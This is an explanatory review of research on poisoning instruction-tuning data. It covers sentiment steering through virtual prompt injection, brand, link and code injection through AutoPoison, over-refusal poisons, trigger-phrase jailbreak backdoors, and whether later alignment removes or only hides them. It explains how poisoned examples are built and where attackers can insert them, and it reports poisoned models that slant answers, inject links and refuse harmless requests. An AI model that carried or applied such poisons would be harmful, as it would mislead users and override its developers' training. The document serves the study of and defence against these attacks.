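# Sentiment steering and content injection in instruction tuning: do the poisons survive later alignment training?

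## Biased-answer poisons and the training that follows them

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data, and the developer unknowingly trains the model to behave as the attacker chose. Much of the research on poisoning language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, concerns blatant failures, in which a secret phrase in the question makes the model produce gibberish or instructions for a crime. A biased-answer poison is less obvious because the model stays fluent and helpful while its answers lean for or against something, or keep mentioning a product.

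Two papers showed that such poisons work. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model that turned negative when a question concerned Joe Biden. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, trained models that worked McDonald's into answers on unrelated subjects. Both teams tested their models straight after the poisoned training. Developers of commercial chatbots usually train the model further to make it more helpful and less harmful, and neither experiment shows whether the bias survives that training.

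### The order of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of how a language model is trained, because its developers published the data and the intermediate model for every stage. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, scientific papers and code, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Two much shorter rounds follow, one on material that strengthens mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents.

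A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Instruction tuning*, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), addresses this by training the model to imitate example answers to instructions. *Preference optimization* then trains the model using judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from these judgments to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a scoring model. Olmo 3 uses DPO, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning with rewards based largely on checks a program can perform, such as whether a sum is right.

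*Safety tuning* uses examples that teach a model to decline dangerous requests. It has no fixed place in this order because a developer can put those examples in the instruction data, the preference data or both. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) put them in both in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their instruction set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals, and their preference data came from a collection about harmlessness. *Later alignment* means any clean safety tuning or preference optimization that follows the poisoned stage.

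### Where an outsider can add data

Anyone who can post on the web can try to get text into pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments planted under web pages would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed developers' quality filters. Multiplied together, these figures give about 0.13% of all documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

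Attackers have a harder time reaching the data used in later training stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 2026 paper on models that act as software agents, draws a firm distinction between the stages because an attack on instruction or preference data assumes access that an ordinary web user does not have. Yan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get such access by publishing a poisoned dataset and promoting it until a developer adopts it, or by taking paid work as an annotator. Shu and colleagues add crowd-sourced projects where volunteers sign up anonymously. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point to the outside contractors who gather fine-tuning data.

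The distinction is less clear than the agent paper suggests, because Olmo 3's instruction and preference data both include material from sources open to public contributions. A breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 instruction examples and 30,248 preference pairs from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with ChatGPT. It also lists 7,132 instruction examples and 493 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project.

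A biased-answer poison requires control over the answer, which someone who contributes only questions may not have. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, one large model wrote every preferred answer and one small model wrote every rejected answer. A person whose conversation was used in those pairs supplied little more than the question. Someone who publishes a whole instruction dataset controls both the question and the answer in every example, which makes instruction tuning the natural target. Sanderson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so the final round of Olmo-style training offers even less to corrupt.

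### Poisons, rates and triggers

A *poison* is a set of training examples that an attacker supplies to change the model's behaviour. The *poisoning rate* is its share of the training data, and the *attack success rate* is the share of test answers that show the behaviour the attacker intended. Poisoning rates need care when compared because researchers calculate them differently. Yan and colleagues' rate of 1% means 520 examples out of 52,000. Sanderson and colleagues' rate of 2% at the instruction stage means 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, which is under 0.4% of the whole set. Graf and colleagues count tokens rather than examples.

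A *trigger* is whatever activates a poison. It can be a topic that people raise on their own or a fixed string, such as the sentence Sanderson and colleagues used, "I need an honest answer, no games." Researchers commonly call a poison a *backdoor* if it acts only when its trigger is present. Yan and colleagues use the word for their Biden poison but concede in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" would be more rigorous.

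There are two kinds of biased-answer poisons. *Sentiment steering* slants answers about a chosen topic towards praise or blame. For example, a poisoned model asked to analyse Joe Biden's health care plan analyses it as if the user had also asked it to describe him negatively, which is why the attack is called virtual prompt injection. *Content injection* makes answers mention a chosen brand (such as McDonald's), link, phrase or piece of code.

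The poisons also differ in when they act. The Biden poison is tied to a topic, so a request for a pasta recipe gets a normal answer. The McDonald's poison has no trigger. Shu and colleagues used a method they call AutoPoison to plant the name in answers to randomly chosen instructions, so almost any question may bring it out. An attacker can combine these features freely. For example, Yan and colleagues tied content injection to a topic by making a model insert a line of code whenever a user asked for a Python program.

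Later training on clean data about any subject gives the model examples of answers that don't mention McDonald's. If the poison is about one politician, the later data contains contrary examples only if it happens to include questions about that politician.

### Why ordinary users meet the poison, and why the answers pass

A backdoor with a secret trigger string needs a user who knows the string. In the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, adding the trigger sentence after a harmful request makes the model comply where it would otherwise refuse. This helps a user who knows the trigger and wants the harmful answer, while people who don't know it can use the model for years without seeing the effect.

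When the trigger is a topic, users activate the poison by asking about that topic, and an untriggered poison is activated by any question. Yan and colleagues argue that the attack should be taken seriously mainly because it reaches well-meaning users, who far outnumber people trying to break a model's rules. The attack also leaves no mark on the input, so a developer who reads logs of users' questions will find only ordinary ones.

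The poisoned answers also look ordinary. Shu and colleagues used only clean-label poisons, which here means that each planted answer had to be grammatical, make sense and respond to the instruction. They had a capable language model write these answers. Yan and colleagues read their poisoned model's output by hand and found the bias hard to identify without outside references. None of this output breaks a safety rule, because a model can legitimately criticize a politician's health plan or write a sentence about a restaurant.

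Safety training opposes a jailbreak backdoor more directly than it opposes a biased-answer poison. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety alignment as training meant to prevent outputs such as discriminatory speech and instructions for hurting people. In the typical preference pair it gives, an appropriate refusal is preferred to an answer with harmful or prohibited content. A jailbreak backdoor produces the kind of answer rejected in that pair, so safety training pushes against the planted behaviour even when nobody suspects a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues found that either clean DPO or clean RLHF reduced their attack success rate to near zero. But there is no reason for a harmlessness dataset to contain a pair in which a fair account of Biden's health plan is preferred to an unfair one. Such a pair would be an example of *opposing data*, meaning examples or rewards that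 favour an unslanted answer where the poison would act.

Later alignment training may still reduce slant, because preference optimization covers more than safety, and people who compare answers for quality may well mark down a lopsided one. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade their models' answers, the negatively steered ones scored worse than those of the clean model. An ordinary preference dataset could therefore happen to include examples that favor balanced answers over slanted ones, provided that it covers the topic. Experiments are needed to find out how many it includes and whether they are enough to counter the poison.

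### Measuring what survives

To say how much of a poison survives, one needs a clean model for comparison, trained in the same way on data without the poison. *Retention* is the share of the poison's effect that remains after later training:

retention = (poisoned rate after − clean rate after) ÷ (poisoned rate before − clean rate before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the later training, and each rate is the share of test answers that show the attacker's intended behaviour.

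In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a poison makes a model praise a phone maker. After instruction tuning, the poisoned model praises the company in 50% of test answers and the clean model in 10%, so the poison accounts for 40 percentage points. Both models then go through the same preference optimization, on data from annotators who liked upbeat answers. The poisoned model ends at 45% and the clean model at 25%. The poison now accounts for 20 points, so retention is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

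A researcher who measured only the poisoned model would see praise fall from 50% to 45% and report that almost all of the poison's effect survived. Measuring the clean model once, before the later training, hardly helps. The estimate of how much survived becomes (45 − 10) ÷ 40, or about 88%, even though most of the praise in the final model would have been there without any attacker.

A real clean model's baseline can be above zero, and later training can shift it. Yan and colleagues' clean model gave negative answers to none of the test questions about Biden, but to 6% of those about OpenAI and 10% of those about abortion. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In an unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, ordinary DPO raised that rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data held no overt example of the behaviour. In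 the official version of Tülu 3, another open model, the rate fell slightly during DPO. Knowing only that a model has been through DPO is therefore little help in predicting which way its baseline moved.

Graf and colleagues measured the quantities the formula requires, though for a poison in the pretraining data followed by clean instruction tuning. They planted a preference for one brand over a rival and compared the probabilities that the model gave to sentences favouring each, which is a less direct test than reading its answers. In their smallest model, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison's effect was 18.6 points before instruction tuning and 7.4 points after, so about 40% of it remained. In their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, so about 14% remained.

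Retention is a ratio, so it is unreliable when the original effect is small. At the lowest poisoning rate in the same experiment, the effect on the smallest model fell from 3.0 points to 1.8. That is 60% retention, but a one-point change in either measurement would change the figure a lot.

### Removed, weakened or hidden

A retention figure applies only to the prompts that the researcher tested. A figure near zero may mean that the later training *removed* the poison, so no prompt draws the biased answer more often than it would from the clean model. It may also mean that the poison is *hidden*, inactive on the tested prompts but still active on others. An intermediate figure usually means that the poison is *weakened*, so the same kinds of question still draw the biased answer, but less often. A poison can be both weakened and hidden.

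*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a related setting, that bad behavior can stay hidden after benign training. The researchers first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the malicious answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. When the researchers told the model to format its reply as a Python string, which resembles the bad training data, malicious answers were about ten times as common. The rate was still only 0.41%, so the benign training had largely worked, but the standard test missed what remained. A sentiment poison might similarly disappear from answers to direct questions about a politician but remain in, say, a short story about the politician. A test made only of direct questions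 could not show whether the poison had been removed or only hidden.

Sanderson and colleagues make the stronger claim that clean preference training deactivates their jailbreak backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoned instruction data and poisoned preference data with the same trigger have a greater effect together than either does alone. This doesn't establish the claim, because those runs included no clean preference training. Their three-stage experiment tests it more directly. They poisoned the instruction tuning, ran a clean round of DPO, and then ran RLHF with poisoned preference data, which failed to revive the backdoor. For that trigger, in the one 8-billion-parameter model they tried, the result looks more like removal than deactivation.

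## Virtual prompt injection: bias tied to a topic

The Biden poison is a case of virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### Earlier ways to slant a model

The idea of slanting a model on one subject predates virtual prompt injection. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to summarize news articles accurately, but with a flattering slant if the article contained a chosen word. A second model rated the sentiment of the summaries, and training pushed the summarizer towards higher ratings when the word was present. The share of positive summaries for such articles rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, and one summary described an escaped lion as "badass". A standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, because an article has many acceptable summaries and the model only had to pick a more positive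 one.

This method requires control over the training process. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried poisoning only the data. They added 79,960 slanted summaries to a training set of 204,045, and positive summaries rose by 12.5 points. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that about a hundred examples, all correctly labelled, could change how an instruction-tuned model treated a chosen phrase across many tasks. Yan and colleagues then showed that a similarly small number of examples could slant a chatbot's open-ended answers.

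### The hidden instruction

Yan and colleagues define the attack by what the poisoned model M should do with an instruction x. The attacker picks a *trigger scenario*, which is a set of instructions X_t with something in common, and a virtual prompt p, the instruction that no user types. The model should behave as follows:

M(x) = an answer to x followed by p, if x belongs to X_t

M(x) = an answer to x alone, otherwise

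The attacker specifies X_t with a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden", because nobody can list every question about him. In the sentiment experiments, the virtual prompt p was an instruction to make the model's overall sentiment towards the topic "subtly more negative" or "subtly more positive" where appropriate.

To create the poisoned examples, an attacker has a more capable model answer questions about the topic with the virtual prompt attached, then keeps the questions and slanted answers but removes the prompt. A developer who searches the data for an instruction to criticize Biden will therefore not find one. Yan and colleagues explain on their project page that the model learns to follow instructions in general from the clean examples and picks up the slant from the poisoned ones.

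Virtual prompt injection can also teach a model useful behavior, not only bias. Yan and colleagues used "Let's think step by step" as the virtual prompt and reasoning problems as the trigger scenario. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and its answers became more than three times as long.

### How far the answers moved

The main experiments used Alpaca 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model made by instruction-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples. Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones, and trained a separate model for each combination of topic and direction of slant. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, called the "teacher" below, wrote the answers in both the original and the poisoned examples.

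They then asked each model 200 open-ended questions about its topic, leaving out any that closely resembled a training question. ChatGPT rated the sentiment of every answer from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative. The table gives the share of answers with the slant the attacker wanted. "Prompt typed" means the researchers explicitly added the virtual prompt to each question.

| Slant | Topic | Clean model | Clean model, prompt typed | Poisoned model | Teacher, prompt typed |
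|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Negative | OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Negative | Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Positive | Joe Biden | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Positive | OpenAI | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Positive | Abortion | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

The poisoned model was far more negative about Biden than the clean model was when explicitly told to be negative. Alpaca 7B follows such instructions poorly. The teacher, a stronger model, follows them better, and the poisoned model learns the teacher's slant from the poisoned examples. In all three negative settings, the poisoned model scored within five points of the teacher. The formal definition therefore needs a qualification, because in practice the poisoned model answers much as the teacher would if given the prompt.

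Even the teacher's answers about Biden were far from 100% negative. Some test questions leave little room for criticism, such as which president Biden served under as vice president or what his key achievements are. The slant is also mild in many of the answers that count as negative. Asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the poisoned model listed much the same proposals as the clean model, then added that many critics think they don't go far enough. ChatGPT scored that answer −2. The 44.5% figure counts such answers together with much harsher ones, so it measures how often the slant appears, not how strong it is.

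Positive steering had less room to shift answers about Biden and OpenAI because the clean model was already positive in more than four-fifths of them. The poison raised the share of positive answers by 10.5 points for Biden and 15 for OpenAI, but by 37.5 for abortion, where the clean model was positive only about a third of the time. Even so, it converted 60% of the Biden answers that were not already positive, 83% of those for OpenAI and 58% of those for abortion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also reports difficulty creating positive bias, in more than 1,000 evaluations where the attacker controls the whole training process. An effect of only 10 points also makes it hard to measure how much of the bias survives later training.

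The bias spread little to related topics. Yan and colleagues tested each negatively steered model on nine related topics. In the model steered against Biden, the share of negative answers rose by 1.5 percentage points on Kamala Harris and by half a point on Donald Trump. The largest increase was 5.3 points, on DeepMind, in the model steered against its rival OpenAI. The clean model already answered 35.5% of the Trump questions negatively, not far below the poisoned model's rate for Biden.

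The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on general instructions. On their target topics, GPT-4 graded the negatively steered models lower on a scale of 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The teacher's score on Biden fell by a similar amount when it was given the prompt, from 7.8 to 5.7, so GPT-4 seems to have marked down the slant itself. Positive steering lowered scores less, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Preference judges that grade the same way would penalize negative steering more than positive steering.

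### Injected code

Yan and colleagues poisoned a model to insert a harmless line of code, which only printed a fixed message, into Python programs. The poisoned model inserted the line in 39.6% of its answers to 164 Python problems and 3.0% of its answers to Java problems. The clean model never inserted it in the Python answers. The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the Python problems, compared with 9.8% for the clean model, so the extra line did not make its code less reliable.

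In this case the poisoned model inserted the line much less often than the teacher, which did so 95.7% of the time when it was given the prompt. Yan and colleagues suggest several reasons. The training examples asked for new code, whereas the test asked the model to complete unfinished code. The line could also go almost anywhere in a program, which makes the pattern harder to learn, and it is unrelated to the user's request, unlike a negative remark about Biden in an answer about him.

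The AutoPoison baseline, which attaches its hidden prompt to randomly chosen instructions, did worse. With the Python prompt and the same number of examples, the line never appeared in the test answers. With the negative Biden prompt, AutoPoison reached 10.5%. The attacker evidently needs examples on a subject to tie a behaviour to it.

### How many examples the attack needs

Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.05% to 2% of the training data. At the lowest rate, 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples the share rose to 40%, and by 520 it had levelled off. Code injection took more data. It began to work at 0.5%, or about 260 examples, and levelled off at 2%.

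Only 26 of the 52,000 training examples were poisoned, but they made up a large majority of the examples about Biden, because the original Alpaca data contains just seven instructions that mention him. An attacker would have the same advantage on any subject that a general-purpose dataset barely covers.

Each figure comes from a single model tested on 200 questions. For a result near 44.5%, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. That is much too small to explain the jump from 0% to 26%, but it could explain small differences in results between neighbouring poisoning rates.

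### Clean examples on the same topic

In an early test of opposing data, described in an appendix to the paper, Yan and colleagues kept the poison at 0.5% of the training set and added unbiased answers to questions on the same subject. They did this for both the Biden and Python poisons.

| Clean examples on the topic, as a share of training data | Negative answers on Biden | Python answers with the injected line |
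|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

With equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, each poison lost about half of its effect. With two clean examples for every poisoned one, the Python poison lost almost all of its effect, while the Biden poison kept nearly 30%. This may be because a clean Python program directly conflicts with inserting the line, while a fair answer to one question about Biden is compatible with a critical answer to another.

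The balance of poisoned and clean examples on the topic seems to matter more than the overall poisoning rate. In the unmodified data, 26 poisoned examples produced 26% negative answers. Ten times as many poisoned examples produced 29% when the data also included about 130 clean Biden examples.

The Alpaca data also happened to contain more clean examples about Python than about Biden. It already had 131 Python examples, which caused the drop from 29.3% to 17.1% in the table. It had only seven mentions of Biden, which the table counts as 0%. To lower the Biden figure to 13%, the researchers had to add about 520 clean examples on that single politician. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could cover the popular programming languages this way but could hardly cover every controversial subject.

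This experiment mixed clean and poisoned examples in a single training stage, so the model learned a compromise between them. In later alignment training, the clean data arrives after the model has learned the slant, and often as judgments between answers instead of examples to imitate. The ratios in the table can't be assumed to hold in that setting, but they do show that even clean examples that directly oppose the slant on the same topic may weaken a sentiment poison without removing it.

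### Are obscure topics easier to steer?

OpenAI was the easiest target for negative steering, and abortion was the hardest. Yan and colleagues guess that a model is easier to steer on topics that appear less often in its pretraining data. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the data contains a lot about it, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject.

A simpler explanation for most of the difference is that the abortion examples probably contained less negativity to learn from. With the prompt in its context, the teacher was negative in 76.5% of its answers about OpenAI but only 34.0% of those about abortion, and the student ended up close to the teacher on both topics. Positive steering also shifted answers about abortion more than those about any other topic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's views on abortion were fixed.

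Another appendix gives better support for the guess. There, Yan and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA raised the rate of negative answers roughly three-quarters of the way from the clean model's rate to the teacher's on both Biden and OpenAI. On abortion, the rate rose only about a sixth of the way, from 12.5% to 16.0%. A shortage of negativity in the examples can't explain that small rise, because full training on the same topic brought the model nearly to the teacher's rate. Perhaps long-established associations are harder to change with a lighter method like LoRA, but three topics are too few to separate the effect of the amount of pretraining text from everything else that distinguishes a company from a moral dispute.

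Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested many more triggers in their summarizer and found no clear relationship between a trigger's frequency and its effect. The common word "Twitter" raised positive summaries by 28.3 points and the rare word "Mozilla" by 29.5, but "Studebaker", also rare, raised them by only 9.0. Invented names worked nearly as well as the best real ones. The researchers measured frequency in news articles rather than in the pretraining data, so their result casts doubt on the guess but doesn't refute it.

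### Larger models and models already aligned

Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to negative steering with full training, and it made code injection less effective. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at treating an irrelevant line of code as noise. With LoRA, they tested models of up to 65 billion parameters. Negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest, and those about abortion rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. They conclude that larger models are more susceptible where the effect has room to grow. The increase for Biden is within the margin of error for 200 questions, but the increase for abortion is less likely to be due to chance.

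Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They mixed poisoned answers about Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality, into passages from books at rates of 0.5% to 2%. Larger models generally learned the bias more readily, although the relationship became statistically significant only after the fourth of five passes through the data. In Google's Gemma 2, however, the larger versions learned it less.

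All of those open models had been safety-tuned before Bowen and colleagues poisoned them, but the tuning didn't protect them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were vulnerable too, scoring close to the maximum for bias after training on the same poisoned data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's moderation system blocked a poisoned GPT-4o mini but not the other models.

Yan and colleagues had earlier run their own attack on GPT-3.5 through the same service. The poisoned model answered 29% of the Biden questions negatively, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. Alpaca's rate was higher, at 44.5%, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that alignment partially protected GPT-3.5.

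Results on other aligned models vary widely. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used virtual prompt injection to steer sentiment in four open chat models. It succeeded in 13.8% of cases on Llama 2 7B, 39.0% on Llama 3 8B, 72.7% on Mistral 7B and 81.7% on Llama 2 13B. The highest and lowest figures are both from Llama 2 models, so differences in how developers aligned the models are unlikely to explain the spread. On three of the four models, a single inserted trigger word worked better than a topic.

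In all of these experiments, the models were aligned before they were poisoned. The results show that an attacker can plant a bias in an aligned model, but not whether later alignment training would weaken an existing one.

### No training after the poison

Yan and colleagues did not train any poisoned model further, even in the appendices or the GPT-3.5 test. Their proposed defences are filtering the data before training and adding a debiasing prompt to the user's question at the time of use.

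Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did take this extra step with their summarizer, training the slanted model further on clean news summaries. Its lead over the original model in positive summaries fell from 24.1 points to 3.6. By the retention formula, about 15% of the effect remained, but the original model did not get the same extra training, which could have shifted its baseline. The clean training was also supervised training on the same task and used no preference judgments.

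## AutoPoison: brand names and links in ordinary answers

With AutoPoison, their untriggered method, Shu and colleagues made models mention McDonald's in answers about dinner parties, cologne and web programming.

### Letting a model write the poison

The attacker starts with an ordinary training example, an instruction p with a good answer r. They add a request to the instruction, such as to mention a certain brand, and send the result to a capable language model, which again acts as the teacher. The teacher writes a new answer, r′, that responds to the instruction and mentions the brand. The attacker then discards the added request and replaces the pair (p, r) with (p, r′). Because the teacher writes the new answers, producing thousands takes the attacker little more effort than producing a few.

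Virtual prompt injection creates its examples in nearly the same way, except that its attacker starts from questions about a chosen topic.

Shu and colleagues see another advantage in having a model write the answers. One language model's text is fairly predictable to another, so training can make such answers more likely without disturbing the trained model's other behaviour.

AutoPoison's "clean-label" requirement is named after a term from research on classifiers, where a person checking the data would find every label correct. A free-text answer has no label to check, so it has to read well and fit the instruction, but it doesn't have to be true. The poisoned models' own answers often weren't. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Another was asked for its favourite Calvin and Hobbes strip and described one, probably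 invented, in which Calvin talks Hobbes into going to McDonald's.

### How often the brand appeared

The main experiments used OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022, in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The training set had 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. Shu and colleagues picked 5,200 of these at random and, using GPT-3.5 as the teacher, poisoned between 520 and all of them, or 1% to 10% of the training set.

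The AutoPoison paper tested the models on Dolly, a separate set of 15,011 human-labelled examples with a different mix of tasks. An answer counted as a success if it contained the brand's name at all.

McDonald's appeared more often as the poisoning rate rose, but it was never common. The highest mark on the results chart's scale is 6%, so even the largest model, at the highest poisoning rate, mentioned it in fewer than one answer in ten. A separate chart for the 1.3-billion-parameter model tops out at about 3%.

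We would expect these low rates from a poison without a trigger. Nothing about an instruction indicates whether the attacker poisoned it, so at a 10% poisoning rate, a model that imitated the data perfectly would mention McDonald's in roughly one answer in ten. The researchers also had the models pick the most likely next token at every step, which tends to suppress anything a model would do only occasionally. The Biden poison wasn't limited in this way, because nearly all the training examples about Biden were poisoned.

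The poison makes the brand name appear but doesn't control what the answer says about it, and an answer can count as a success in this test even if it criticizes the brand. For example, when asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain.

Content injection makes retention easier to measure because a clean model almost never mentions the brand unprompted. The test set is also large. At a mention rate of 3%, the choice of questions gives a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a researcher could detect a fairly small change after later training.

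### How natural the answers looked

Shu and colleagues also made poisons without a teacher by inserting the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random place in the original answer. They compared the two kinds of training data on three measures of text quality.

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case Vicuna-7B. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

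A perplexity of 4 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, so lower values indicate more fluent text. The *coherence* score measures how close the answer is in meaning to the instruction by comparing numerical representations of the two. *MAUVE* measures how closely a whole collection of answers resembles the reference answers, with 1 as the best score. The table includes a variant, described below, in which the poisoned answers are refusals.

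| Training answers | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand inserted by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Fixed refusal message | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Answers with the brand inserted by hand score better on coherence and MAUVE because the rest of the text stays the same. But a phrase inserted mid-sentence is easy to spot and nearly doubles the perplexity. It also had much less effect on the trained models, perhaps because a randomly placed phrase has no connection to the surrounding text, which leaves the model little to learn from.

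AutoPoison barely changed the quality of the models' answers. In the largest model at a 10% poisoning rate, perplexity rose from 2.55 to 2.78, coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.66, and MAUVE stayed at 0.81. The benchmark results are less informative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.36% with the poison and 25.39% without it. Guessing would give 25% because each question has four options, so the model had no knowledge on this test for the poison to damage.

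In an appendix to the AutoPoison paper, GPT-4 graded the teacher's answers to a set of benchmark questions on a ten-point scale. Ordinary answers averaged 8.07 and answers with the brand 7.95. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, negative steering on Biden lowered the poisoned Alpaca model's GPT-4 score by two points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and models, but it suggests that preference training with a judge like GPT-4 would do little to stop a model from mentioning a brand.

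### Model size, brand and teacher

Larger OPT models picked up the brand more readily, which Shu and colleagues link to the larger models' greater ability to generalize. They also tested two Llama models about the same size as the largest OPT. At poisoning rates of up to 5%, Llama 7B mentioned the brand about as often as that OPT model, while Llama 2 7B mentioned it less. The newest model was the most resistant, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The paper lists plain Llama 2, not the chat version, so earlier safety training probably doesn't explain the difference.

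Model size matters differently when the poison is in the pretraining data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A model that learns a poison easily also doesn't necessarily keep it, since the larger models that Graf and colleagues poisoned lost more of the effect during instruction tuning.

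The choice of name also mattered. Besides McDonald's, Shu and colleagues tried "Ristorante Pecorino", a rare name with an obvious meaning, and "Snake Emporium", a fictional brand, which appeared most often. This fits the guess by Yan and colleagues that a model is easier to steer on subjects it has read little about. But the name "Snake Emporium" doesn't make clear what the company sells, so it may simply fit into more answers than McDonald's does. With only one name of each kind, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

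An attacker doesn't need a commercial model as the teacher. When Shu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 Chat 13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, the poison worked about as well.

### Links

In another version, the teacher added a YouTube link to its answers. A link is useless unless the model reproduces it exactly, so Shu and colleagues counted only exact copies. Even so, they reported that the link "works surprisingly well".

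The poisoned model also presented the link as whatever the user seemed to want. It called the link a source of election information when asked about the ballot in Wisconsin and a recipe when asked about Chantilly cream, but the link led to the same video each time. A user can't judge such an answer by reading it, because the sentence around the link is reasonable. Shu and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method to send users to a particular website, or to make a coding assistant refer to malicious scripts.

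### Refusals

AutoPoison can also make a model less helpful. In the over-refusal attack, the teacher declines a harmless request and gives a plausible reason, and the poisoned model learns to do the same. When asked which US state is the largest, one model replied that it couldn't answer because it had no access to real-time information.

Shu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to identify *informative refusals*, or refusals that include a reason, and counted them. The most affected models gave a few hundred in about 15,000 answers, or roughly 3%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour fastest, so susceptibility did not simply rise with model size here. Asking the teacher to act as a cautious assistant produced poisons that caused more refusals.

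The baseline for this attack was a fixed message saying that the assistant couldn't follow the instruction. As this message made up more of the training data, the models gave fewer informative refusals, because they learned to copy the message, which gives no reason for refusing.

Later alignment could weaken or strengthen this poison. GPT-4 gave the teacher's refusals an average score of only 4.36, so preference data that rewards helpful answers should discourage them. But safety tuning includes many refusals, and a model that already refuses too much might refuse even more after it.

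### The same number of examples on one topic

Yan and colleagues compared AutoPoison with their own attack on Alpaca 7B, using the same teacher, hidden prompt and number of poisoned examples (520). The table gives the share of answers on the topic that showed the intended behaviour.

| Intended behaviour | Clean model | AutoPoison | Topic-tied poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on Joe Biden | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
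| Negative on OpenAI | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
| Negative on abortion | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| Positive on Joe Biden | 82.5% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Positive on OpenAI | 82.0% | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Positive on abortion | 35.5% | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| Line inserted in Python code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |

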